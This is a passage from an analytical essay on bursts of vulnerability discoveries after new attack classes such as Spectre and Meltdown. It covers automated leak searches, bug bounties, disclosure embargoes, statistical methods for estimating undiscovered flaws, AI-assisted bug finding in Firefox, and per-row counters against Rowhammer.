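This arrangement exposed combinations that nobody had reported. Three predictors, four training strategies and three chip designers (Intel, AMD and Arm) give 36 combinations, and earlier work had demonstrated 14 of them. Canella and colleagues demonstrated another 16 and failed with the remaining six. Twelve of the 16 came from four overlooked pairings of a predictor with a training strategy, which all worked on chips from all three designers. For the other four, the researchers made known attacks on return predictions work on AMD chips. They count only the four pairings as new attacks.

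Canella and colleagues showed that in one of the four, the victim of a Spectre v2 attack can itself train the predictor by repeatedly running its own branch with valid inputs. They warned that this might defeat fixes that flush or isolate the predictor before the victim runs, and Training Solo confirmed this in 2025.

The search produced two more attacks, both of the Meltdown type: Meltdown-BND and the bypass of Intel's protection keys. Other researchers had already recommended a barrier after Intel's bounds-checking instructions, but they had classed the problem as Spectre. Measurements suggested that these instructions involve no prediction, so Canella and colleagues attributed the leak to a delayed fault.

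*SoK* (2021), a later survey of software defences against Spectre, adopted the tree's names and credits it with revealing several new variants. But Canella and colleagues ran their tests with the defences turned off, using code written to be vulnerable. Their results show what the processors can be made to do, but a complete attack on a protected system takes more work.

The tree was also less reliable for ruling out attacks. Six other triggers, including division by zero and reads beyond a segment limit, produced no leak. The researchers suggested reasons but acknowledged that their experiments might have failed. Later work found leaks from both division by zero, which an attack called divider state sampling exploits, and reads beyond a segment limit, which AMD processors can transiently ignore. An empty place in the tree is therefore worth testing, but one failed test does not rule out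 a later attack.

### Automatic search

Testing every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Moghimi, Lipp and colleagues (2020), in *Medusa*, wrote a program called Transynther that recombines parts of known Meltdown-type attacks at random. It varies the kind of read that fails, the preparation before the read and the page-table bits of the address. Some of those bits had never been part of a successful attack. Transynther also inserts unrelated instructions to shift the timing.

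Transynther runs each test for two seconds while it keeps filling the processor's buffers with known values, and counts the test as a hit if it recovers those values through the cache. For the hits, it then puts a different letter in each buffer, so the letter that leaks suggests which buffer it came from.

The researchers ran about 46,500 tests on three Intel processors in 26 hours of computing time, and about 5,100 of the tests leaked data. After removing near-duplicates and analysing the rest by hand, they kept 100 and described them in 14 groups. Many belonged to known attacks, including RIDL and Fallout. Moghimi and colleagues concluded that all known Meltdown-type attacks have one root cause, a failed read that passes on whatever data is available first. Thousands of leaking tests can therefore come from a single design decision, so their number is a poor measure of the number of defects.

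The new attack, Medusa, leaks data from part of the line fill buffers that RIDL had already exploited. It picks up only data that the processor is combining into larger writes, for instance while copying a block of memory, so an attacker has far less unrelated data to sort through. The researchers recovered a private encryption key after collecting data for at most seven minutes.

Transynther looks for variants of known attacks. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft and ETH Zurich tested more broadly. They extended a tool called Revizor to check whether processors keep programs, the kernel and virtual machines isolated from one another. Revizor generates random instructions and data for both an attacker and a victim, and the researchers choose the page-table settings and the type of boundary between the two.

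In each test, the tool runs the same program with different victim data. Some leakage is acceptable, because operating systems are not designed to hide which addresses a victim has used. A simulation predicts this permitted leakage. If two runs have the same attacker data and the same predicted leakage, the attacker's measurements should also be the same. A hit is a pair of runs that breaks this rule, whatever the mechanism.

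Measurements vary from run to run even without a leak, so the tool starts with 15 per input and increases the number to 320 if it sees a difference. It reports a hit only if the difference remains statistically clear. The whole study covered six Intel and AMD processors and took 88 machine-days, with almost 30 million programs and only two false alarms. The tool detected all six known types of leak that the set-up could trigger. It also found four new ones:

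- On an AMD Zen 4 processor, one virtual machine could read another's memory, one bit at a time, if the other machine had recently used it.
- On the same processor, an ordinary program could read values from roughly the last 32 writes to memory, even if the kernel had made them.
- Two leaks exposed the contents of system registers, which AMD did not consider sensitive enough to fix. They contradicted AMD's earlier claim that its processors were not vulnerable to leaks of this kind.

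Even this search drew on earlier disclosures. The researchers chose each configuration because at least one known leak could occur in it. They did not test attacks that train branch predictors across a boundary, so their results don't cover new versions of Spectre v2.

AMD investigated the two serious leaks and named them transient scheduler attacks. According to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), they start with a "false completion". The processor expects a read to finish quickly and lets dependent instructions start, but the read has not actually succeeded. Those instructions briefly receive invalid data, which can come from two places:

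- The first-level cache uses short tags to speed up its searches. A tag can match although the cache does not hold the requested data, and the read then receives whatever is stored under that tag.
- The store queue holds writes in progress. A read can match a write whose data are not ready, and it may then receive data from an older write that used the same place in the queue.

The processor later repeats the read correctly. Unlike in Meltdown, the invalid data does not determine what the processor fetches into the cache, so the usual way of recovering a secret fails. The data can still affect how long other instructions take. Transynther would probably have missed this leak, because it recognised only values it could recover directly through the cache.

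The attacks, which AMD calls a new class, resemble data sampling. In both, a read passes on stale data before the processor has finished checking it. AMD's new microcode makes the VERW instruction clear the affected structures, and Intel had adapted the same instruction for this purpose in 2019. AMD's flaws became public more than seven years after Meltdown, so a burst can continue after researchers run out of ideas to test by hand.

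### Money and attention

In March 2017 Intel started a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Intel opens bug bounty program to all* (2018) reports that it was initially open only to invited researchers and paid up to $30,000 for a critical hardware flaw. Intel opened the programme to everyone six weeks after Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed. SecurityWeek's *Intel Opens Bug Bounty Program to All Researchers, Offers up to $250,000* describes a special offer, which ran until the end of 2018, for flaws of the same kind as Meltdown and Spectre. It paid up to $250,000 for a critical flaw and up to $100,000 for one of high severity.

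Microsoft's *Speculative Execution Bounty Launch* (March 2018) offered up to $250,000 for a new category of attack and up to $200,000 for bypassing Microsoft's fixes in Windows or its Azure cloud service. A bypass could earn almost as much as a new category, so researchers had a strong reason to attack the fixes. Phillip Misner of Microsoft, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft kicks off bounty program for speculative execution bugs*, expected that others were already exploring new methods. The bounty was meant to encourage that research and coordinated reporting of its results.

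These sums are the most the companies offered, and do not show how much they paid or how much extra research the offers produced. The timing is consistent with some effect, because the RIDL team sent Intel its first report in September 2018, while Intel's special offer was open. But the bounties cannot explain the start of the burst, because two teams had reported Foreshadow in January 2018, before either company announced its offer.

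Judging by the names on the papers, established researchers seem to have produced much of the early work. Moritz Lipp and Michael Schwarz, who helped discover Meltdown, also worked on the 2019 classification and on Medusa. Jo Van Bulck worked on both Foreshadow and the classification. The 2018 disclosures probably changed the topic of these researchers' work more than the amount of it. That shift would still lead to more variants of one class, and perhaps to less research on others.

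### Embargoes and the calendar

Embargoes delayed the publication of these attacks by between about four and 14 months.

| Attack | Reported to the manufacturer | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | 7 months |
| RIDL | September 2018 | 14 May 2019 | About 8 months |
| Fallout | January 2019 | 14 May 2019 | About 4 months |
| TSX asynchronous abort | September 2018, according to its discoverers | 12 November 2019 | About 14 months |
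| Medusa | 24 June 2019 | 12 November 2019 | Less than 5 months |
| Transient scheduler attacks | June 2024 | 8 July 2025 | About 13 months |

One slow repair can hold back later discoveries until they all become public together. RIDL and Fallout were reported to Intel about four months apart but became public on the same day. The reports of TSX asynchronous abort and Medusa were about nine months apart, if the RIDL team's disputed account is right. Moghimi and colleagues explain that Medusa had to wait because several of their demonstrations used TSX asynchronous abort, so publishing them would have revealed a flaw that Intel had not yet fixed.

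In 2019, no attacks appeared for months, then several came out in May and more in November. The reports to Intel, however, were spread from September 2018 to June 2019. Embargoes explain much of the bunching on particular days, but they cannot explain why researchers found so many flaws within two years.

A long delay also gives a manufacturer time to find related flaws, which are then disclosed on the same day as the first. According to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7029*, AMD identified several routes for transient scheduler attacks after reviewing the Microsoft study. AMD's July 2025 announcement covered four CVE numbers, all from one testing project.

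### Fixes that block one route

The best figures on narrow fixes come from software. Google keeps a record of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, examined the 24 detected in 2020 and found that six were closely related to flaws already public. For some of the six, attackers needed to change only a line or two of code. Stone (2022) and Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, reported higher shares for 2022.

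| Period | Exploited flaws detected and disclosed | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The numbers are too small to establish a rise from 2020 to 2022, since chance alone could explain the difference. Stone also doubts that attackers ever exploited one of the six cases from 2020. The evidence is stronger that attackers often returned to places where they had succeeded before, since more than a fifth of the flaws in 2022 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

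A series of flaws in Internet Explorer shows how this happens. JScript, the browser's old scripting engine, has a garbage collector, which frees memory that a script no longer needs. To do this safely, the collector must track every variable that still refers to the memory. JScript failed to track some variables while it was running a callback, a function in the script that the engine calls in the middle of another operation. The script could then keep using memory that the engine had already freed, an error that attackers can often use to take control of a program.

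- In December 2018, researchers discovered attacks that used an untracked variable for the current object.
- In September 2019, they detected attacks that used the list of values passed to a callback during sorting. Microsoft's patch failed to stop even the original demonstration.
- In November 2019, Microsoft closed that gap and also repaired the same fault in a different callback.
- In January 2020, attackers reached the values through their individual names instead of through the list.
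- In April 2020, Microsoft repaired a further flaw of this kind, which involved temporary pieces of text. It first listed the flaw as exploited but withdrew that a day later.

Google attributed the four exploited flaws to a single attacker, who used the same method each time. The flaws arose because the engine did not track every variable, but each patch dealt only with particular variables or callbacks. The September 2019 patch was neither correct, which Stone defines as leaving no way to exploit the reported flaw, nor comprehensive, which means also covering all its variants.

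Some classes have no central place to make such a repair. To stop Spectre variant 1, Linux developers have to find and protect vulnerable checks one by one. Canella and colleagues report that a scanning tool listed 736 possibly vulnerable checks in April 2018, when the kernel contained only about 15 of the new protections. Many were false alarms, but the number of protections had grown to around 120 by 2019. Developers had also removed protections in 13 places.

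Google's counts include variants that did not result from incomplete patches. In 2020 attackers exploited a flaw in Apple's font software that closely resembled one reported to Microsoft in 2014. Both companies had built on the same Adobe code more than 20 years earlier, and nobody was clearly responsible for carrying a fix from one product to the other. At least two of the nine variants from early 2022 were old flaws that had been successfully fixed and later returned. The share of variants is therefore an upper limit on the share of flaws that resulted from incomplete patches.

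The counts also cover only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Attacks that resemble earlier ones may be easier to recognise, which would make the share of variants too high. Analysts can miss a relationship between two flaws, which would make the share too low. The counts do not measure how often a fixed flaw leads to an exploited variant. That share must be far smaller, because manufacturers fix thousands of flaws each year and Google recorded only 41 exploited flaws in 2022.

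### Variant analysis

Stone mainly recommends treating each detected attack as information about where other flaws are. Engineers first look for the root cause, because if they know only how one attack works, they can do little more than block that attack. They then carry out variant analysis, in which they look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product, examine the affected component more thoroughly and find out why their automatic tests missed the flaw. Separately, someone checks whether the proposed patch removes the root cause. Stone recommends involving the person who reported the flaw before the patch is released.

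Intel's search after the first Foreshadow reports is one example of what this can achieve. In another, Stone examined a 2020 patch for a Windows printing component and found that Microsoft had replaced the memory addresses an attacker could send with offsets. An attacker could still get data copied outside the intended area by a slightly different route. Microsoft received a working demonstration in September 2020 and in January 2021 released a fuller fix that checked that all copying stayed within that area.

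Variants found this way may already be in use by attackers. Stone writes that different attackers increasingly exploited the same flaws, and that researchers reported flaws that later turned out to be in use. Fixing a variant can therefore stop an attack that nobody has noticed.

It is harder to say how many attacks variant analysis would prevent. Stone argues that better patches could have prevented at least half of the exploited flaws detected in early 2022. That may be true, but the attackers might have found other flaws. They would still have had to spend time and money finding them, which is the main benefit Stone claims. Manufacturers also have to balance a thorough search for variants against the need to protect users quickly.

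A complete repair can also be undone later. Stone (2022) separately describes a flaw in Safari for which developers closed every known route in 2013, including some that the original report had not mentioned. Two large code revisions in 2016 undid part of the repair, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by the time Apple fixed it again in 2022. The developers had added an automatic test in 2013, but it checked only the route in the original report, and it did not reveal the flaw when Stone ran it on the vulnerable version.

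## What a burst says about the number of undiscovered flaws

Bounties, publicity and automatic tools help researchers find more variants each year, but they do not change how many flaws a product shipped with. The number found each year depends on how many flaws remain and how likely people are to find each one. Disclosing a new vulnerability class sharply raises that likelihood, so a burst can follow whether few or many flaws remain.

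### Two products with the same first year

Suppose researchers start looking for variants in two products. Product A has 20 undiscovered flaws, each with a discovery rate of 0.5 a year. Product B has 1,000 that are much harder to find, each with a rate of 0.008 a year. If the rates stay constant and researchers find the flaws independently, a flaw with rate r has a probability of e^(−rt) of remaining undiscovered after t years. A product that starts with N such flaws should yield N(1 − e^(−r)) finds in the first year. That is 20 × 0.393, or 7.9, for product A and 1,000 × 0.00797, or 8.0, for product B.

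| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 20 | 1,000 |
| Expected finds in year 1 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Expected finds in year 2 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Expected finds in year 3 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Flaws left after three years | 4 or 5 | 976 |

A count of eight in the first year is only about 1.3 times as likely with product A as with product B, so the developer can learn almost nothing from it about how many flaws remain. Counts from later years help more, because eight, five and three in successive years are nearly 30 times as likely with product A as with product B.

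That comparison assumes that people search equally hard every year. If interest in product B instead fades, and effort drops to 60% of its original level in the second year and 37% in the third, the expected finds are 4.8 and 2.9. These are the same as for product A, although about 984 flaws remain in product B. Extra effort can also hide the decline in product A for a year. If researchers slightly more than double their effort in the second year, they can expect to find eight flaws again. Only about four are then left, so they can't find another eight in the third year, however hard they look.

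Researchers usually look harder for variants after a disclosure and later move on to other work. A drop in published variants is therefore weak evidence that few remain undiscovered, unless there is a separate measure of how hard researchers were looking.

### Estimating the total from the decline

Engineers have long used reliability growth models to estimate from the decline in finds how many faults a program still contains. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the earliest in 1972. Their model assumes that a program starts with N faults, that all of them are equally likely to appear next, and that engineers repair each one immediately without adding another. If each fault contributes an amount φ to the discovery rate, the rate starts at φN and falls to φ(N − i) after i finds, so the waits between finds grow longer. Engineers then choose the values of N and φ that best fit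 the observed waits.

The Goel-Okumoto model turns the same idea into a smooth curve. The expected rate of finds at time t is Nbe^(−bt), where b is a constant. Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* applied this model to security flaws.

For two periods of equal length and equal effort, the calculation is short. If people find n₁ flaws in the first period and n₂ in the next, the estimated total is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). The expected counts for product A give the right answer, 20. Real counts vary by chance, and the estimate is very sensitive to them:

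| Finds in year 1 | Finds in year 2 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 6 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | No finite estimate |

Larger numbers would reduce this problem, but the models would still depend on their assumptions. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment lists three that all such models share. The software must be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. It must not change except for repairs. Time must be measured by testing effort, so that a month with ten testers counts for more than a month with one.

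Ozment adds that a sudden spike in discoveries may mean that someone has found a new technique for finding flaws. The models also assume that the times between discoveries are independent, which is false if one discovery shows people where to look for the next. A burst of variants after a disclosure is such a spike, so the models are least reliable during a burst, which is also when a developer most wants to use them. In his later dissertation, Ozment chose not to fit a discovery model to his data because the discoveries depended on one another.

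Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. A third product might have 15 easy flaws, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.002. The expected finds in the first three years are 7.9, 5.6 and 4.2, so the supply appears to be running out. The formula gives a total of 27 flaws when the product started with 1,015, because the decline comes almost entirely from the easy ones.

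### Estimating it from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two teams searching for flaws. If one team finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m of these are found by both, the estimated total is N = n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with four in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its ten finds are presumably about a third of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams know of 18 flaws, so 12 would remain undiscovered.

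This method works even if effort varies over time, but the teams must search independently. If both teams read the same paper and start in the places it mentions, they will share more flaws than independent teams would, which lowers the estimate. If they had shared only two flaws, the estimate would have been 60. After a disclosure, almost everyone has read the same paper, so the estimate is probably too low. If teams deliberately divide the work, they share fewer flaws and the estimate is too high.

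Capture-recapture also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two independent one-year searches of the product with 15 easy and 1,000 hard flaws would give an estimate of 27, the same as the decline did. The estimates match because the expected overlap between two such searches equals the expected drop in finds from the first year to the second, so their agreement does not confirm that either is right.

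Another method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, without estimating how many kinds there are. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If an automatic test has produced 200 crashes, and six flaws have each caused exactly one, the chance that the next crash reveals a new flaw is about 6/200, or 3%. That 3% could come from one undiscovered flaw or from a thousand very rare ones.

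Marcel Böhme proposed in 2018 treating software testing as a search for species, with each test as one animal caught and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The statistics of species discovery can then help a tester decide whether to run a fuzzer for another week.

The estimate applies only to the same fuzzer with the same settings. For example, Blacksmith could not have found the hand-built pattern that flipped bits on one phone memory chip, because its settings excluded such patterns. More runs would only have moved the estimated chance of a find closer to zero.

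### Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

Rescorla tested for a decline using ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities maintained by the American standards institute NIST. He looked at four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a clear downward trend. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a product. Of the four years he examined, only 1999 showed a clear decline.

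Rescorla fitted one curve to all the flaws, ignoring the differences between years, and the fit implied that people find half of them within about two and a half years. He considered this too optimistic because programs released late in the study could not yet have any old flaws, which made old flaws look rarer than they were. He concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and that the enormous effort spent on finding flaws might not be making software measurably safer.

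His data do not rule out rapid depletion either. For Red Hat Linux, the fitted curve implied that half the flaws would be found in about 20 months, but the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate. With only 51 flaws, the test could easily have missed a real decline.

Rescorla also had no measure of effort other than the number of finds. Cramer raised a further problem in a reply on the security mailing list Bugtraq. When people learn of a new kind of mistake, they search many programs for it, so finds of that kind cluster in time. Rescorla acknowledges this possibility with an invented class, the "Foo Overflow", which people find everywhere until the easy cases run out. He had too little data to analyse each class separately, so his result describes finds of all classes in a product taken together and cannot show whether a single class runs out after a burst.

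Ozment and Schechter used better records in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced each reported flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prioritize security, through the history of the source code to find out when it had entered. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would plausibly produce.

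The decline was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws reported during the study. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and the only one that fitted acceptably estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. But they could not measure how much effort went into the search, and fewer people may have been looking in the later years. To keep the data independent, they had also combined closely related flaws found within a few days of each other into one. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removes much of the clustering that defines a burst.

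OpenBSD also shows that an early estimate can be far too low. In 2005 Ozment had fitted ten models to 39 flaws found during the first 30 months of OpenBSD 2.2. Two of the models fit the data. One estimated that four flaws remained, with a plausible range of 0 to 18, and the other about 11. His later study with Schechter began with version 2.3, released less than six months after version 2.2. Over the longer period it covered, people reported more than 80 flaws that were already in version 2.3 at its release. The top of the earlier range implied a total of only 57. The later study drew on more databases, which may explain part of the gap, but Ozment replaced his earlier result and wrote that depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly than he had predicted.

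Longer studies support the view that finding flaws partly depletes the supply. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data, up to 2020. OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

The influence of effort is harder to remove. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people who contributed fixes rose and fell with the number of fixes. The people who fix flaws are not always the people who look for them, but the result is still a reason not to treat a count of fixes as a measure of how many flaws exist.

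### How often two people find the same flaw

If a product has few flaws, people who search it independently should often find the same ones. Ozment looked for such overlap in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit several people with the same discovery. At least two people had found the flaw independently in 14 of 182 credited cases (7.7%). This probably understates the rate, because the bulletins record only reports that arrived before Microsoft released a patch, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

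Two studies in 2017 reached different answers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained a private collection of exploits (working programs that attack a flaw). According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would find and publicise one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. Over the whole period of the collection, 40% became public. According to a slide from a talk on the study at Black Hat, a security conference, the choice of time interval can change the rate significantly.

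The flaws in the RAND collection survived for 6.9 years on average, but their lifespans varied widely. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted ten years or more. Neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the program explained the difference. Large differences in how easy the flaws are to find would produce such a spread, and would also make the estimates of the total far too low.

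Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The first edition, from July, drew quick criticism, and Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two errors:

- They had relied on the word "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database. Many of the duplicates came from Google's own testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person who had sent several reports.
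- They had applied their rates to the secret stock of flaws held by the NSA, the American intelligence agency. The original summary, by Herr and colleagues, suggested that rediscovery of secrets kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected each year. The correction describes the calculation as a thought experiment at best.

For the revised edition in October, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted only reports from different parties. The overall rate was 12.7%.

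| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Several people independently reported a flaw to Microsoft before the patch | 7.7% |
| RAND | A flaw in a private collection became public within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | Different parties reported the same serious flaw | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | The same | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | The same | 21.9% |

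OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. Herr and Schneier gave a provisional rate of 6% to 9% for Chrome while they were correcting its data, so the result depends heavily on what counts as the same discovery. The studies also cover different kinds of search. Many bug bounty hunters test the same popular products with similar tools, while the RAND collection came from one group that kept its findings private.

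In a capture-recapture calculation, RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate would mean that a year of public research finds about one in 18 of the comparable flaws. The true share is probably lower, because studies of rediscovery include only flaws that someone has already found, and those tend to be easier to find than the rest.

The timing of rediscoveries is further evidence that searches are not independent. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android occurred within a month of the first report, partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is public. But Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, had gone unnoticed for about two years when researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. Ozment suggests several reasons for such coincidences, including shared tools and the discovery of a new class, which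 sends many people looking for the same mistake. Frequent rediscovery during a burst may therefore mean that people are looking in the same places, rather than that few flaws are left.

### Sparse or dense flaws

Specialists often frame this dispute as whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what an attacker could use, whereas if they are dense, an attacker who loses one flaw can soon find another. Rescorla argued that if flaws are so dense that finding them does not reduce the supply, publishing one gives attackers something to exploit on computers that nobody has patched yet and prevents almost no future attacks. He limited this argument to routine finds of known kinds and thought that research into new classes might still be worthwhile.

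*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) supports a more favourable view, using evidence from Chrome and Firefox. It uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how difficult flaws are to find, and concludes that finding and patching flaws clearly makes it harder for attackers to discover usable ones. This can be true even if many flaws remain, because removing the easy ones leaves those that are harder to find.

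The number of reported flaws is weak evidence of how many remain. In OpenBSD, people reported 140 flaws in about 21 million lines of new or changed code. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that well-written code contains three to six defects of all kinds per thousand lines, or roughly 64,000 to 128,000 defects in this code. If one in a thousand is a security flaw, the reports already account for all of them. If one in a hundred is, between 640 and 1,280 existed and most are still there. Nobody knows the right fraction, and a modest change in it can change the conclusion from few remaining flaws to many.

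The density of reported flaws can also vary within one product. Code introduced in OpenBSD 2.4, which included new encryption software, had 33 reported flaws per million lines, while code introduced in version 2.8 had none. People probably searched the encryption code harder, so the difference in reported flaws may overstate the difference in actual flaws.

Density also depends on the searcher. Product B's 1,000 flaws are practically inexhaustible for people who find eight a year. If a new tool made every flaw a hundred times easier to find, researchers could expect to find 551 in the first year, and only about 90 would remain after three. Researchers using the same tool on product A would find 20 flaws and then no more. A large increase in search power can therefore let researchers tell the two products apart within a year, which they cannot do with ordinary effort.

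### What AI has found in old code

AI systems have begun to provide such an increase. A newsletter by the security researcher known as the grugq relays an April 2026 report that Anthropic's model Mythos had helped Mozilla identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Neuhaus and Plattner had only slightly more, 292 reports, for several years of Mozilla's history, although one report may not correspond to one vulnerability. Professional researchers and bounty hunters had also been examining Firefox for many years, and Shi and colleagues had found that it was becoming less vulnerable.

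If most of the 271 are real and old, the earlier decline in flaws found in Firefox reflected the limits of human search as well as an improving product. The total then could not have been in the low dozens, because the number of flaws found is a lower limit on the number that existed. That limit holds whatever one assumes about search effort, so it is more reliable than any of the estimates from earlier finds.

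However, the total may overstate how many exploitable, long-standing flaws Firefox had. The same newsletter quotes xarkes, a researcher who went through the code changes, CVE entries and bug reports behind the total, advised people to relax and asked whether there was too much hype. A vulnerability in such a list may be hard or impossible to exploit by itself. Some may also be recent, because developers add code to Firefox all the time. Showing that long-audited code still contained many flaws would require tracing when each one entered the program, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

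Overlap between searches would also help estimate how many flaws remain. OpenAI has said that its tool Codex Security independently identified vulnerable patterns matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that many networks rely on. If the six were a fair sample, the tool would catch about two-thirds of the flaws that other people can find. But six is a small sample, and matching a vulnerable pattern is a weaker result than a working attack. The six also exclude any flaws that both the tool and the other searchers missed. AI models that learned from similar code and similar published bugs may well miss the same flaws, so two of them could produce nearly identical findings and still leave many flaws undiscovered.

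The flaws found by AI search will also look like a burst, so a steep rise in reported flaws in 2026 does not mean that software became worse that year. A later fall would be good evidence that flaws were running out only if developers kept running tools at least as capable on the same code. The evidence would be stronger if a tool of a different design also found little.

### Counting within a hardware class

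The estimators need a fixed set of separate things to count. The flaws in old OpenBSD code come close to this, because each has a location and a date when it entered the code. Variants of a processor attack do not form such a set, because their number depends on the unit of counting. The results of Transynther's search can be counted as about 5,100 leaking tests, 100 distinct cases, 14 groups or a single root cause.

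The boundary of the class also depends on how broadly one defines the cause, which determines whether Foreshadow counts as a variant of Meltdown. This especially affects capture-recapture, because someone has to decide whether two teams found the same flaw. A broad definition increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while a narrow one can leave no overlap.

The set of flaws also changes over time. Processor makers release new designs, and a fix can create something new to attack. For example, bypassing retpoline became possible only after Google invented it. Each bypass of a Spectre v2 fix adds to the number of published variants without reducing the number of undiscovered flaws left from January 2018. Fitting a reliability growth curve to the yearly number of Spectre attacks therefore would not give a meaningful estimate of the total.

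The arithmetic can still be useful within a narrow, well-defined search. The Revizor study detected all six known types of leak that its set-up could trigger and found four new ones. Treating the six known types and Revizor's ten as the results of two searches, with six types in common, gives an estimated total of 6 × 10 / 6, or ten, so no further types would remain. This result is encouraging for the conditions that Revizor tested, but it cannot cover what the search excluded, such as new versions of Spectre v2.

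Overlapping discoveries are weaker evidence that few flaws remain when they come right after a disclosure. Two teams independently reported Foreshadow to Intel within three weeks in January 2018. The match is better explained by both teams working on closely related questions and having the skills to find this flaw than by a scarcity of similar flaws, which capture-recapture might suggest. Other similar flaws did exist, as the later data-sampling attacks showed. Although the match was poor evidence of how many others there were, it was good evidence that attackers might find Foreshadow too.

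Rowhammer is one of the few cases where an early count can be compared with a later one. In the same four banks of graphics memory, GPUHammer's method flipped 22 bits and GPUThor's flipped 57,247. Two runs of GPUHammer's method would probably have flipped mostly the same bits, which would have suggested that few others were vulnerable. No statistical correction of its results could have revealed the other vulnerable bits, because the method could not flip them.

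Counting products works better than counting flaws because memory modules have clear boundaries. Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules it tested. If those were a random sample of the market, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of modules resisted the attack. The sample was not strictly random, but the inference is reasonable because every bit flip proves that the module is vulnerable.

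The same calculation can also underestimate vulnerability. The standard patterns flipped no bits on the 42 modules in the TRRespass study. Applied to Rowhammer in general, that result would have implied that at most 7% of modules were vulnerable. TRRespass then flipped bits on 31% of them.

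## Fixes aimed at a whole class, and how they have held

If a fix removes the cause shared by all the flaws in a class, nobody needs to know how many remain undiscovered. Engineers have tried such fixes for Rowhammer by counting every row activation, for Spectre by proving what speculation can reveal, and for memory errors in software by changing the programming language.

### A counter for every row

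Target row refresh (TRR) failed on DDR4 partly because its trackers had room for only a few rows. In April 2024, as Ho, Hsiao and Ryoo (2026), in *ARTA*, recount, the standards body JEDEC added per-row activation counting (PRAC) to the DDR5 standard. Every row has its own counter, stored in extra cells in the row itself, so an attacker can't overload the tracker by using more rows. The counters work together with an alert signal:

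1. Each time a row closes, the chip reads the row's counter, adds one and writes it back.
2. When a counter reaches a set threshold, the chip alerts the memory controller.
3. The controller may continue for up to 180 nanoseconds, enough for about three more activations. It needs this time to find out why the chip raised the signal, which can also indicate a transmission error.
4. The controller then pauses normal traffic and sends one, two or four commands. Each gives the chip 350 nanoseconds to refresh the neighbours of a heavily used row and reset that row's counter.

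The alert matters as much as the counter because it lets the chip get more time for extra refreshes when needed. TRR has to fit its extra refreshes into the time reserved for scheduled ones. Qureshi and Qazi (2024) calculate in *MOAT* that with perfect counts but no alert, an attacker could still activate a row about 2,200 times if the chip dealt with one aggressor row every four refresh intervals.

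### Why exact counts did not make Panopticon safe

JEDEC modelled PRAC on Panopticon, an earlier design from Microsoft. Panopticon puts a row in a queue each time its count rises by a fixed amount, such as 128. The chip deals with the queued rows in order of arrival during ordinary refreshes and sends an alert only if the queue overflows.

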